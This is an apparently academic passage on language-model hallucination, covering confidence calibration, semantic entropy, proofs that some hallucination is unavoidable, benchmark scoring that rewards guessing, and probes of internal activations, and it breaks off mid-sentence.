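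In one example, Kadavath and colleagues asked a model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and it estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although they had trained the model only on questions without articles. The question was the same both times, so the model can't have been responding only to how hard it looked.

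A model can have a high chance of being right without knowing the answer. Owain Evans suggested the example of asking a model to name a composite number (a product of two smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A model that picked numbers in that range at random would be right about three quarters of the time.

### How post-training changed GPT-4's calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training, using the probabilities the model gave to each lettered option on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. OpenAI called the base model "highly calibrated" and reported that post-training reduced its calibration significantly.

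*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compares models' confidence with their accuracy on practice questions from the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 gave one group of answers an average probability of 0.96, and 93% of them were right. Among GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability, only 55% were right.

Post-training may distort the scale of a model's confidence without destroying the information in it. The network gives each option a score, and the software divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If one of two options scores five points higher than the other, its probability is 99.3% at a temperature of 1 but 88% at a temperature of 2.5, and the order of the options stays the same. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model they had trained on human feedback looked very badly calibrated at the normal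 temperature, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that this adjustment could not repair.

### Agreement in meaning

Token probabilities are harder to use for answers in full sentences, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so a model may divide its probability between them and appear unsure about the capital of France. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* avoids this problem by sampling ten answers and grouping those that imply each other. If the groups $C_i$ have probabilities $p(C_i)$, the semantic entropy is

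$$-\sum_i p(C_i)\log p(C_i).$$

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, counting each answer equally gives an entropy of about 1.03 (with natural logarithms).

The researchers used semantic entropy to predict wrong answers in 30 combinations of models and tasks, including trivia, biomedical questions and arithmetic word problems. The models were post-trained models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording, 0.698 for a version of Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false self-evaluation, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states. The classifier did worse when the new questions differed from its training questions.

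Semantic entropy can count a difference in detail as uncertainty. When a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others the date 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. It also misses errors that a model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception from its training text may give the same wrong answer ten times, with an entropy of zero. An invented citation is probably easier to catch, because a model with no real case to recall is likely to invent a different one on the next run.

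These results are hard to reconcile with the indifference claim, at least for the models tested. But the signal appears only when someone compares several answers, so it could exist without affecting which answer the model gives.

### Why base models are often calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, suggest why models can be calibrated on the meaning of their answers without being trained for it. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with half a billion to 72 billion weights, using trivia, difficult factual questions and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even very small ones, and the more accurate base models were no better calibrated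 than the rest.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the error that training reduces. Suppose that, on certain questions, a base model gives 70% of its probability to its favourite answer but is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its error by making that answer less probable, and training should already have made this change if it is easy to learn. But to make it, the network must have information about which answer it is likely to give before it generates the first word. They therefore predict that a model will be calibrated wherever it can anticipate the distribution of its own answers. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left to make, but they have only partial proofs and experiments for the other steps.

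In one of those experiments, several base models received a small amount of extra training to predict the distribution of their own answers to mathematical word problems. The models that could learn this easily were also better calibrated. Calibration broke down when base models worked through mathematical problems step by step. Their most common answer was then nearly always right, but too few of their sampled answers matched it, so the models appeared underconfident. On this theory, this happens because a model often can't predict its final answer before doing the working.

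The theory also gives a reason why some post-training harms calibration. When a model is trained to imitate example responses, matching their probabilities lowers its error, but when it is trained to maximise a reward, matching those probabilities need not increase the reward. Among three versions of a Mistral model, the base version and the one trained on example responses were better calibrated than the one also trained on preferences between responses.

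Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen3. The post-trained versions had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC across model sizes and three ways of measuring confidence. The effect seems to depend on the model and the kind of training.

Damage to a model's calibration may be repairable. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small pre-trained model, Gemma-3-12B, to recalibrate GPT-4o, reducing its expected calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

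### Reasoning models and rewards for calibration

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and results on their stated confidence are mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable ordinary models in 33 of 36 settings, including on knowledge questions that both answered about equally accurately. The paper attributes this to the reasoning itself, during which a model's stated confidence can fall when it considers an alternative and rise again when it rejects that alternative.

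*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) also found better calibration on tests of reasoning, but the gains were less consistent on factual questions, which matter more for hallucination. Small reasoning models trained on worked examples were often worse calibrated on these questions than ordinary assistants, and open-source reasoning models answered "I don't know" less often.

Later work gives a reason to expect overconfidence. Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, so a model receives no penalty for being confident when it is wrong. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), such a reward does not produce calibration, and models tend to state the same few confidence values for right and wrong answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise describes these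 models as often overconfident in wrong answers, despite their progress in mathematics and coding.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) therefore adds a penalty for misplaced confidence. The model generates an answer and a confidence $q$. If $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a measure of both calibration and discrimination. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns −0.81, while the same answer with a confidence of 0.1 earns −0.01. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected penalty is

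$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. The model therefore does best to report its actual chance of being right. When it does, its expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so it also does better by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and the new reward improved it.

Others have tried to refine this method. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* objects to training a model through a confidence percentage that the model generates as text. Its method reads confidence in a form that training can adjust directly, and the paper reports that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those it compared on mathematics and code.

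*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) argues that a pre-trained model already has an internal signal of its ignorance, and that training it to express uncertainty mainly makes it better at putting that signal into words. Improvement after such training therefore does not show that the model learned to recognise its ignorance from scratch. Most of the model's errors came with high confidence before the training, but its wrong answers had much lower confidence afterwards. This supports the possibility that human feedback fails to bring out the signal.

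None of these studies measured Carbon or Claude Fable 5.1. The two models' abstentions on AA-Omniscience are some evidence of how willing they are to answer, but a model that guesses often, as Fable does, may still have a good signal of whether its answers are right that it hasn't been trained to use.

### Probabilities of strings and degrees of belief

Inflationists can read these results as evidence that models are sensitive to the limits of their own knowledge. The rodeo example supports this reading, because the prediction rose when the answer became available. Deflationists can answer that a language model reproduces frequencies in text, including how often people hedge or disagree. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when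 they do.

Keeling and Street offer deflationists a more precise objection. A degree of belief is an attitude to a proposition, such as that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, but a model's output probabilities belong to tokens. Researchers therefore need a rule for deriving degrees of belief from token probabilities, and Keeling and Street argue that the obvious rules fail.

Suppose a model is asked whether Fincher directed the film and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, "Sure" 0.1, "No" 0.2, "Probably" 0.1 and irrelevant words the remaining 0.1. If we take the probability of "Yes" as the model's degree of belief, it is 0.5. Adding "Sure", which means the same here, gives 0.6. Dividing by the total for all affirmations and denials, to exclude the irrelevant words, gives 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But this also excludes "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the proposition, and it is unclear how to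 combine a 10% probability of "Probably" with a 50% probability of "Yes". Rewording the question can change all the numbers, even though the proposition stays the same.

The other measures have related problems. The software samples a stated confidence like any other text, so it may be 75% on one run and 95% on the next. Agreement between samples depends on the temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens, and users choose both settings. Keeling and Street suggest using the settings that leave the model's learned probabilities unchanged, but find no positive reason to think the resulting distribution expresses degrees of belief.

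Nakkiran and colleagues partly answer this last concern by explaining why agreement in meaning should match accuracy in base models, but they do not show that the agreement is a belief. They also use a second language model to group many of the answers, so a deflationist can say that the meanings come from outside the model under test, as they do when a person reads its answers.

Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have degrees of belief, but consider the evidence inconclusive. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites further reasons for doubt, including a finding that the degrees of belief models report do not obey basic axioms of probability. These axioms imply, for example, that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to one. People also break such rules, so the finding is better evidence against taking a model's reports literally than against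 its having any beliefs.

Even if the score is not a degree of belief, an AUROC of 0.79 shows that it separates right answers from wrong ones, so the indifference claim still fails. It is also not enough to reply that models are only trained to predict text. Millière and Buckner call this the "redescription fallacy", because a training objective does not completely describe what the trained system does. Deflationists need to show that frequencies in the text can account for the particular pattern of confidence.

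### What would separate the two readings

One way to test the deflationary reading is to compare models that answer different questions correctly. If confidence reflects only how hard a question is in general, a model should be no better at predicting its own successes than another model's. Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of the same size and design on different text. On trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of success was 46.3%, compared with 40.8% on those that only B got right. For B, the figures were 47.7% on its own successes and 40.9% on A's. Each model's predictions therefore contained some information specific to that model, but the differences were small.

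*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found even less self-knowledge. After training on the task, Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama's answers were correct. Qwen may have had an advantage because it could answer more of the questions correctly. But when the researchers showed the models only the questions, they again found little sign that a model has special information about whether it will answer correctly.

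Two other studies suggest that self-knowledge is limited. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found only a weak relationship between how difficult models rated exam questions and which ones they got wrong. In *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of 12 models, stated confidence still predicted whether an answer was right after the researchers controlled for a separate rating of the question's difficulty, but it explained only about one additional percentage point of the variation.

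These results weaken the claim that models have much privileged knowledge of themselves, but not the claim that their confidence is informative about their accuracy. Similarly, a student may have a fair idea of which exam answers were guesses even if a teacher can better predict the student's marks.

A stronger test would use questions whose difficulty the training text does not reveal. Researchers could invent several thousand people and mention each of them equally often in the training text of two otherwise identical models. Model A's text would give the birthplaces of half of them, and model B's text would give the birthplaces of the other half. Every name would then be equally familiar to both models, and nothing in a question would show which model could answer it. If each model were confident only about the birthplaces it had read, its confidence would depend on what it had retained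 rather than on general difficulty or the familiarity of a name.

A deflationist could still attribute that result to how often a name and a place occurred together. The researchers could also ask questions that require an inference, such as which of two invented people was born further north, when no training text compares them. If the model's confidence were calibrated on these questions and higher for its right answers than for its wrong ones, the frequency of particular strings would explain it poorly. The deflationist's explanation would fit better if confidence were calibrated only on birthplaces stated in the text.

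## Proofs that some hallucination is unavoidable

Several authors have tried to prove the floor claim, that the rate of hallucination can never reach zero. A proof that relied on models' lack of reference or understanding would strongly support deflationism, so each proof's assumptions matter.

### Errors that compound

Yann LeCun's argument is the shortest. He supposes that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is entirely correct is then

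$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is 0.001, an answer of 100 tokens has a 90% chance of being correct, one of 1,000 tokens a 37% chance, and one of 5,000 tokens less than a 1% chance. LeCun accepts that training can make $e$ smaller but thinks only a different design can remove the problem. Still, lowering $e$ to 0.0001 raises the chance for 1,000 tokens from 37% to 90%.

LeCun's slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, includes the condition "assuming independence of errors". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems meet this condition. The formula also assumes that a model can never recover from an error, and Miranda questions whether that holds for real systems too.

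Errors are often not independent, because a model that has named the wrong court case will probably also give the wrong judge and the wrong date. Suppose answers of 1,000 tokens contain one error on average. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the answers contain none. If the errors come in groups of ten, there is one group for every ten answers on average, and about 90% of the answers contain no errors.

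Models can also correct themselves, as reasoning models often do before they answer. Suppose again that $e$ is 0.001, but that once an answer has gone wrong, each further token has a 5% chance of putting it right. The probability that the answer is wrong at any given point then levels off at 0.001/(0.001 + 0.05), or about 2%, however long the answer gets. These figures are invented, and a model that doesn't detect its mistakes won't correct them. Miranda treats the question as empirical, and says that if a formula that allows for corrections fits the data better, LeCun's formula is correct algebra but a bad description of the system.

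The formula has no term for what the words mean, and it also applies to anything that produces a sequence step by step, including a person dictating a letter.

### An answer key that no model matches

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu and colleagues (2024) borrow a technique that Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. They count any difference between a model's output and the correct output as a hallucination. They list all the models in some class, including each model at every stage of its training, and then list all possible prompts. They stipulate that the correct answer to the first prompt differs from the first model's answer, that the correct answer to the second prompt differs from the second model's answer, and so on down both lists.

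| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Stipulated correct answer | no | no | yes |

Xu and colleagues prove that if a program can list a set of models, the correct answers can be chosen so that each model is wrong on a prompt assigned to it. More training does not help, because the better-trained version is already on the list and has its own assigned prompt. If prompts have enough possible answers, the correct answer to each one can differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many prompts. Xu and colleagues then extend the conclusion to all computable models.

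*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and notes that it holds whatever a model's architecture, its training or the wording of prompts. The paper acknowledges that the argument assumes correct answers are defined independently of the models on the list. It also concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow, because infinitely many errors can still be rare, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they are very rare among the whole numbers.

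*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar reply, and warns against drawing practical conclusions from such theorems without careful discussion. Although there are infinitely many possible prompts, their probabilities add up to one. For any small number $\varepsilon$, some finite set of prompts therefore covers all but a share $\varepsilon$ of what users ask. A model that answers that set correctly has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$, and the diagonal argument does not rule out such a model. Building one is harder than showing that it could exist, because it needs a source of correct answers.

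The argument also counts some responses as hallucinations that most people would not. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates its own version with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." Any sentence the model generates fails the request, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too. A person would fail too, and "I can't do that" would be a true answer. If hallucination means presenting something false or unsupported as fact, a model can avoid it here by declining.

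### From judging text to generating it

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives an even shorter proof that some hallucination is unavoidable. A model that gives every string a probability above zero will generate false ones with some probability above zero. Language models commonly have this property, but the probability of generating a false string could be so small that nobody would ever see one. Kalai and Vempala therefore set out to prove a lower bound on the rate of hallucination.

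Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala later extended the result with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang. OpenAI, where three of the four worked, published their preprint in September 2025. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Their main idea is that generating valid text is at least as hard as telling valid text from invalid text.

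They divide all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors. The training text comes from a source with probabilities $p$, which they assume contains no errors. The trained model has probabilities $\hat{p}$, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in $E$.

They then set the model a classification test. Half of the test items come from the source of the training text, and so are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from $E$. The rule for classifying an item uses only the model's own probabilities. If the model gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors, the item counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. The share of items that this rule gets wrong is $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

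$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The rule can go wrong in two ways. One is to accept a false text. The model must then give that text a probability above $1/|E|$, while the text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Each such mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the rule's error rate on the test, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

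The rule may also reject a valid text because the model gives it too little probability. At most $|V|/|E|$ of the missing probability can go to other valid texts below the threshold, since there are only $|V|$ valid texts and each one below the threshold gets at most $1/|E|$. If the model puts the right total probability below the threshold, the rest must go to errors.

The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the source. Kalai and colleagues call agreement between these totals a weak form of calibration. It concerns how well the model matches its training text, not whether the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. They expect $\delta$ to be small in base models because, if it were large, simply rescaling some of the probabilities would lower the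 training error. Nakkiran and colleagues give the same kind of reason for ordinary calibration.

Take the birthday of one person, which the source gives correctly but which the model has never seen. There are 365 possible statements, so $|V| = 1$ and $|E| = 364$. A model with nothing to go on gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364. The rule therefore rejects every date. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the valid half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} = 1/2$. No text lies above the threshold, so $\delta = 0$. The inequality gives

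$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 \approx 99.7\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a model will be in this position with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose you have read ten birthday notices, of which five are about Albert Einstein, three are about Kurt Gödel and two are about strangers who appear once each. The singleton rate is the share of notices about people who appear only once, which here is 20%. Turing's method uses this share to estimate the probability that the next notice will be about somebody you haven't read about. If one notice in five has been about someone who never came up again, new names are probably still common.

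According to the theorem, a calibrated base model's hallucination rate on facts with no pattern is roughly at least the singleton rate. For example, Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors need not be about the people who appear once, since the model may have memorised their birthdays. The singletons are used only to estimate how many people are missing from the training text.

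In full, with $N$ training examples and a singleton rate of sr, the bound for birthdays is

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

which holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million birthday notices and a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model will hallucinate at least 18% of the time. With one million notices, the guaranteed minimum is only about 8%, because the estimate is less certain. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do nearly as well as the bound allows. For 100 million notices, its error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best that any such model can achieve.

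This partly explains the pattern in models' errors. Texts mention most capital cities many times, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Many people's birthdays appear either never or only once, in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues report that later experiments largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration.

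The singleton rate explains invented references less well. Publications usually appear in many places, such as journal websites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so Kalai and colleagues expect their singleton rate to be low. Yet models are notorious for inventing publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less well than databases do. The inequality still applies, because a poor model also fails the classification test, but these errors don't set a permanent minimum, since a better model would make fewer of them.

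An extreme case is a model that predicts each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of". It has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding text doesn't have this problem. Similarly, the preprint from OpenAI reports that DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in ten out of ten trials, probably because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and got the right answer.

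### How abstention escapes the bound

In a paragraph headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", OpenAI's preprint gives the counterexample of a system that never hallucinates. The system uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to answer questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3 + 8", and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because it counts "I don't know" as an error whenever the stipulated correct answer is something else.

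The inequality also applies to models that abstain, but it may then guarantee nothing. In the unknown birthday example, suppose that "I don't know" counts as valid but the source always gives the date. A model that always says "I don't know" no longer imitates the source. It puts all its probability on a text that has none in the source, so $\delta = 1$. There are now two valid texts, so the bound is $1 - 2/364 - 1$, which is below zero.

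In effect, the theorem covers calibrated base models that abstain no more often than the text they imitate. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem, because the model must also learn when to use it. In the birthday example, a model that admits ignorance only as often as people do will still have to name a date for some people whose birthdays it doesn't know. Post-training can move a model away from the text's frequencies, because it rewards responses instead of matching how often they occur. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a well-behaved assistant should be badly calibrated in the sense of $\delta$. It could still be calibrated in the ordinary sense.

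Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework and define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated, and that more data alone cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps innovating. This follows from the assumption, shared with Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose there are a million unseen statements and at most a thousand are true. However a model divides the probability it gives them, on average at least 99.9% of that probability will go to false ones.

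A model can avoid this result too, by saying only what was in its training data. If the data include "I don't know", it can say that as well. The assumption about unseen statements is strong, since anyone who knows Peano's and Gödel's birth years can work out which of them was older, even if no text says so. The theorem is about facts that a learner cannot work out this way.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

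Even if assistants can avoid hallucination by abstaining, they don't always do so, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of being right scores better on average by guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

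A penalty for errors changes this, as it does on AA-Omniscience. The table shows the average score for a guess when a wrong answer loses $L$ points. Abstaining always scores zero, so a model should abstain wherever that average is negative.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | $L = 1$ | $L = 3$ | $L = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
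| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The penalties of 1, 3 and 9 make guessing worthwhile above confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 90%. (The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint.) Partial credit for abstaining can have the same effect. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

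Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination will not help much while the main rankings favour guessing. They prefer to change the existing tests and to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can take it into account. Giving models a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

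They also tested whether accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing hallucination. Four models answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, and each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. The model kept its first answer if they agreed and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

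| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check cut errors by between a third and two thirds, but every model's accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require evidence about how companies choose between versions of their models, which Kalai and colleagues do not provide. Their explanation is also convenient for OpenAI, since it blames the whole field's scoring habits for a fault in OpenAI's products. Still, similarly capable models abstain at very different rates, which suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal.

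### Tests that state the penalty

When Kalai and colleagues told the same four models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, the models abstained more as the penalty rose. With a penalty of one point, GPT-5's average score without the consistency check was 0.18 if the question mentioned the penalty and 0.05 if it did not. But the models still answered far too often. With penalties of three and nine points, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

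Smaller models seem to respond even less to a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with between 3 and 8 billion weights. The prompt told them to abstain unless their chance of being right was above a given threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them abstain more, but their abstention rate fell slightly, from 24% to 19%. Moon then added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but changing the threshold still had almost no effect.

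Other experiments had similar results. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied only the size of the penalty between prompts, and according to Moon's summary, the abstention rate hardly changed. *I-CALM* (2026) used a prompt that offered one point for a correct answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and minus one for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Moon reports that models responded much more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors.

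One possible explanation is that the models had no estimate of how likely their answers were to be correct. Moon tested this by giving them the probability. A prompt might show a model its own answer, state that the answer was 80% likely to be correct, and ask whether to give it under a threshold of 50% or 90%. The 12 versions averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this exercise but hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions.

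The small models' reports about their own accuracy contained some useful information. Moon asked them whether their answers were correct, converted the responses into probabilities using questions with known answers, and let a separate program apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this program answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. The models themselves, with the "I abstain" line, answered only 7%. The conversion did not always work on new material. For example, a version fitted to one set of trivia questions did badly on another.

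Deflationists could reasonably treat these results as stronger evidence than any of the proofs. A model that abstains because of the words "I abstain", but not because the threshold has risen from 50% to 90%, does not seem to have understood the rule. However, the evidence comes only from small models and short questions, and the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the stakes, though too weakly.

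Training can make models more responsive to confidence thresholds, but it has not worked reliably. Moon trained one small model to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, the model answered 17% of questions, fewer than the 31% it answered at the stricter 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but it answered 93% of them when asked to keep replies short. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier failed attempt, whose developers blamed the difficulty of learning a consistent strategy for many thresholds at once. The paper proposes a method for training one model to follow any threshold.

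*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out a more basic limit: a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of success. A model needs this ability to answer many questions without hallucinating, though not to say "I don't know" every time.

### Whether the proofs support deflationism

None of the proofs assumes anything about reference or understanding. LeCun's formula assumes a constant risk of error at each step, and the diagonal argument requires a list of models and a set of correct answers that none of them matches. Kalai and colleagues assume that texts divide into valid and false ones and that the learner imitates the source of its training text. Das and Srivastava note that the original framework has no semantic notion of truth. The framework counts a statement as a fact if the source gives it any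 probability above zero.

The bound would therefore apply equally to a learner that understood. For example, a woman might read 100 million birthday notices and remember every one. Someone then reads her names from the same source and insists on a date for each. If the singleton rate is 20%, about one name in five will be new to her, and she will nearly always get the date wrong. She understands what a birthday is, and her words refer to the people she is asked about. Because she would make these errors at the same rate as a model that understood nothing, the errors are not evidence about whether a model understands.

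The theorem in OpenAI's preprint still holds when the training data includes images and other inputs. This answers a possible deflationist reply that the proofs describe learning from text alone and so only confirm that text is not enough. Eyes and hands wouldn't help with the birthdays either, because you can't see a stranger's date of birth by looking at her. You would have to ask her or consult a register. People can do this and a base model cannot, but this real difference is one of access to evidence, and a model with a search engine has some of that access.

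The deflationist has a better reply: according to the theorem, imitation itself causes the errors. The preprint attributes them to fitting models to the distribution of language, and adds that generating one word at a time matters no more than it does for human speakers. This agrees with Bender's point that nothing in the process is designed to ensure truth. It is a fair description of how base models learn, but it fits assistants less well because post-training can reward true answers and abstentions directly.

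The same inequality also causes trouble for the indifference claim. Rearranged, it becomes

$$\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{err} + \frac{|V|}{|E|} + \delta\right).$$

If a calibrated base model has an error rate of 10% and there are far more ways to be wrong than right, its probabilities must separate valid texts from random errors at least 95% of the time. So a model that generates mostly valid text on a subject cannot give valid and false texts the same probabilities. This result is limited because most random errors are easy to reject, and the model may still give a tempting falsehood a high probability. The separation may also reflect how common a statement is rather than whether it is true. The theorem concerns only the model's output probabilities, so it cannot show what inside the model produces them.

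## What models represent internally when they answer falsely

To find out what a model represents when it answers falsely, researchers examine the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and choosing a token. These numbers are called activations, and each token has its own vector of them at each layer of the network. In a small model, the vector may have 4,096 entries. If the claim that models are indifferent to truth is right, nothing in these vectors differs systematically between a model's true statements and its false ones.

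Some experiments look inside a model for a sign that a statement is true, while others look for a sign that the model recognises the person or thing in the question. Recognition could help determine when a model abstains even if the model had no internal sign of truth.

### Reading a signal and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect statements whose truth they already know, run each one through the model and record the vector for the last token at a chosen layer. They pick the last token because its vector can carry information from every word before it. The probe receives the vector $x$ but never sees the words. A simple probe computes

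$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of activations, and the further a vector lies along it, the more confidently the probe rates the statement as true.

A probe that does well on new statements shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares the probe to someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. She makes excellent forecasts by reversing his advice. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own forecasts. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to alter the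 signal and check that the output changes as expected.

A probe can also learn the wrong property, just as an image classifier trained on cows only on grass and camels only on sand may label a cow on a beach a camel. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe trained on true and false sentences could learn instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, or being true and commonly believed.

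### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced a probe that needs no labels. It uses pairs made up of a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and training minimises

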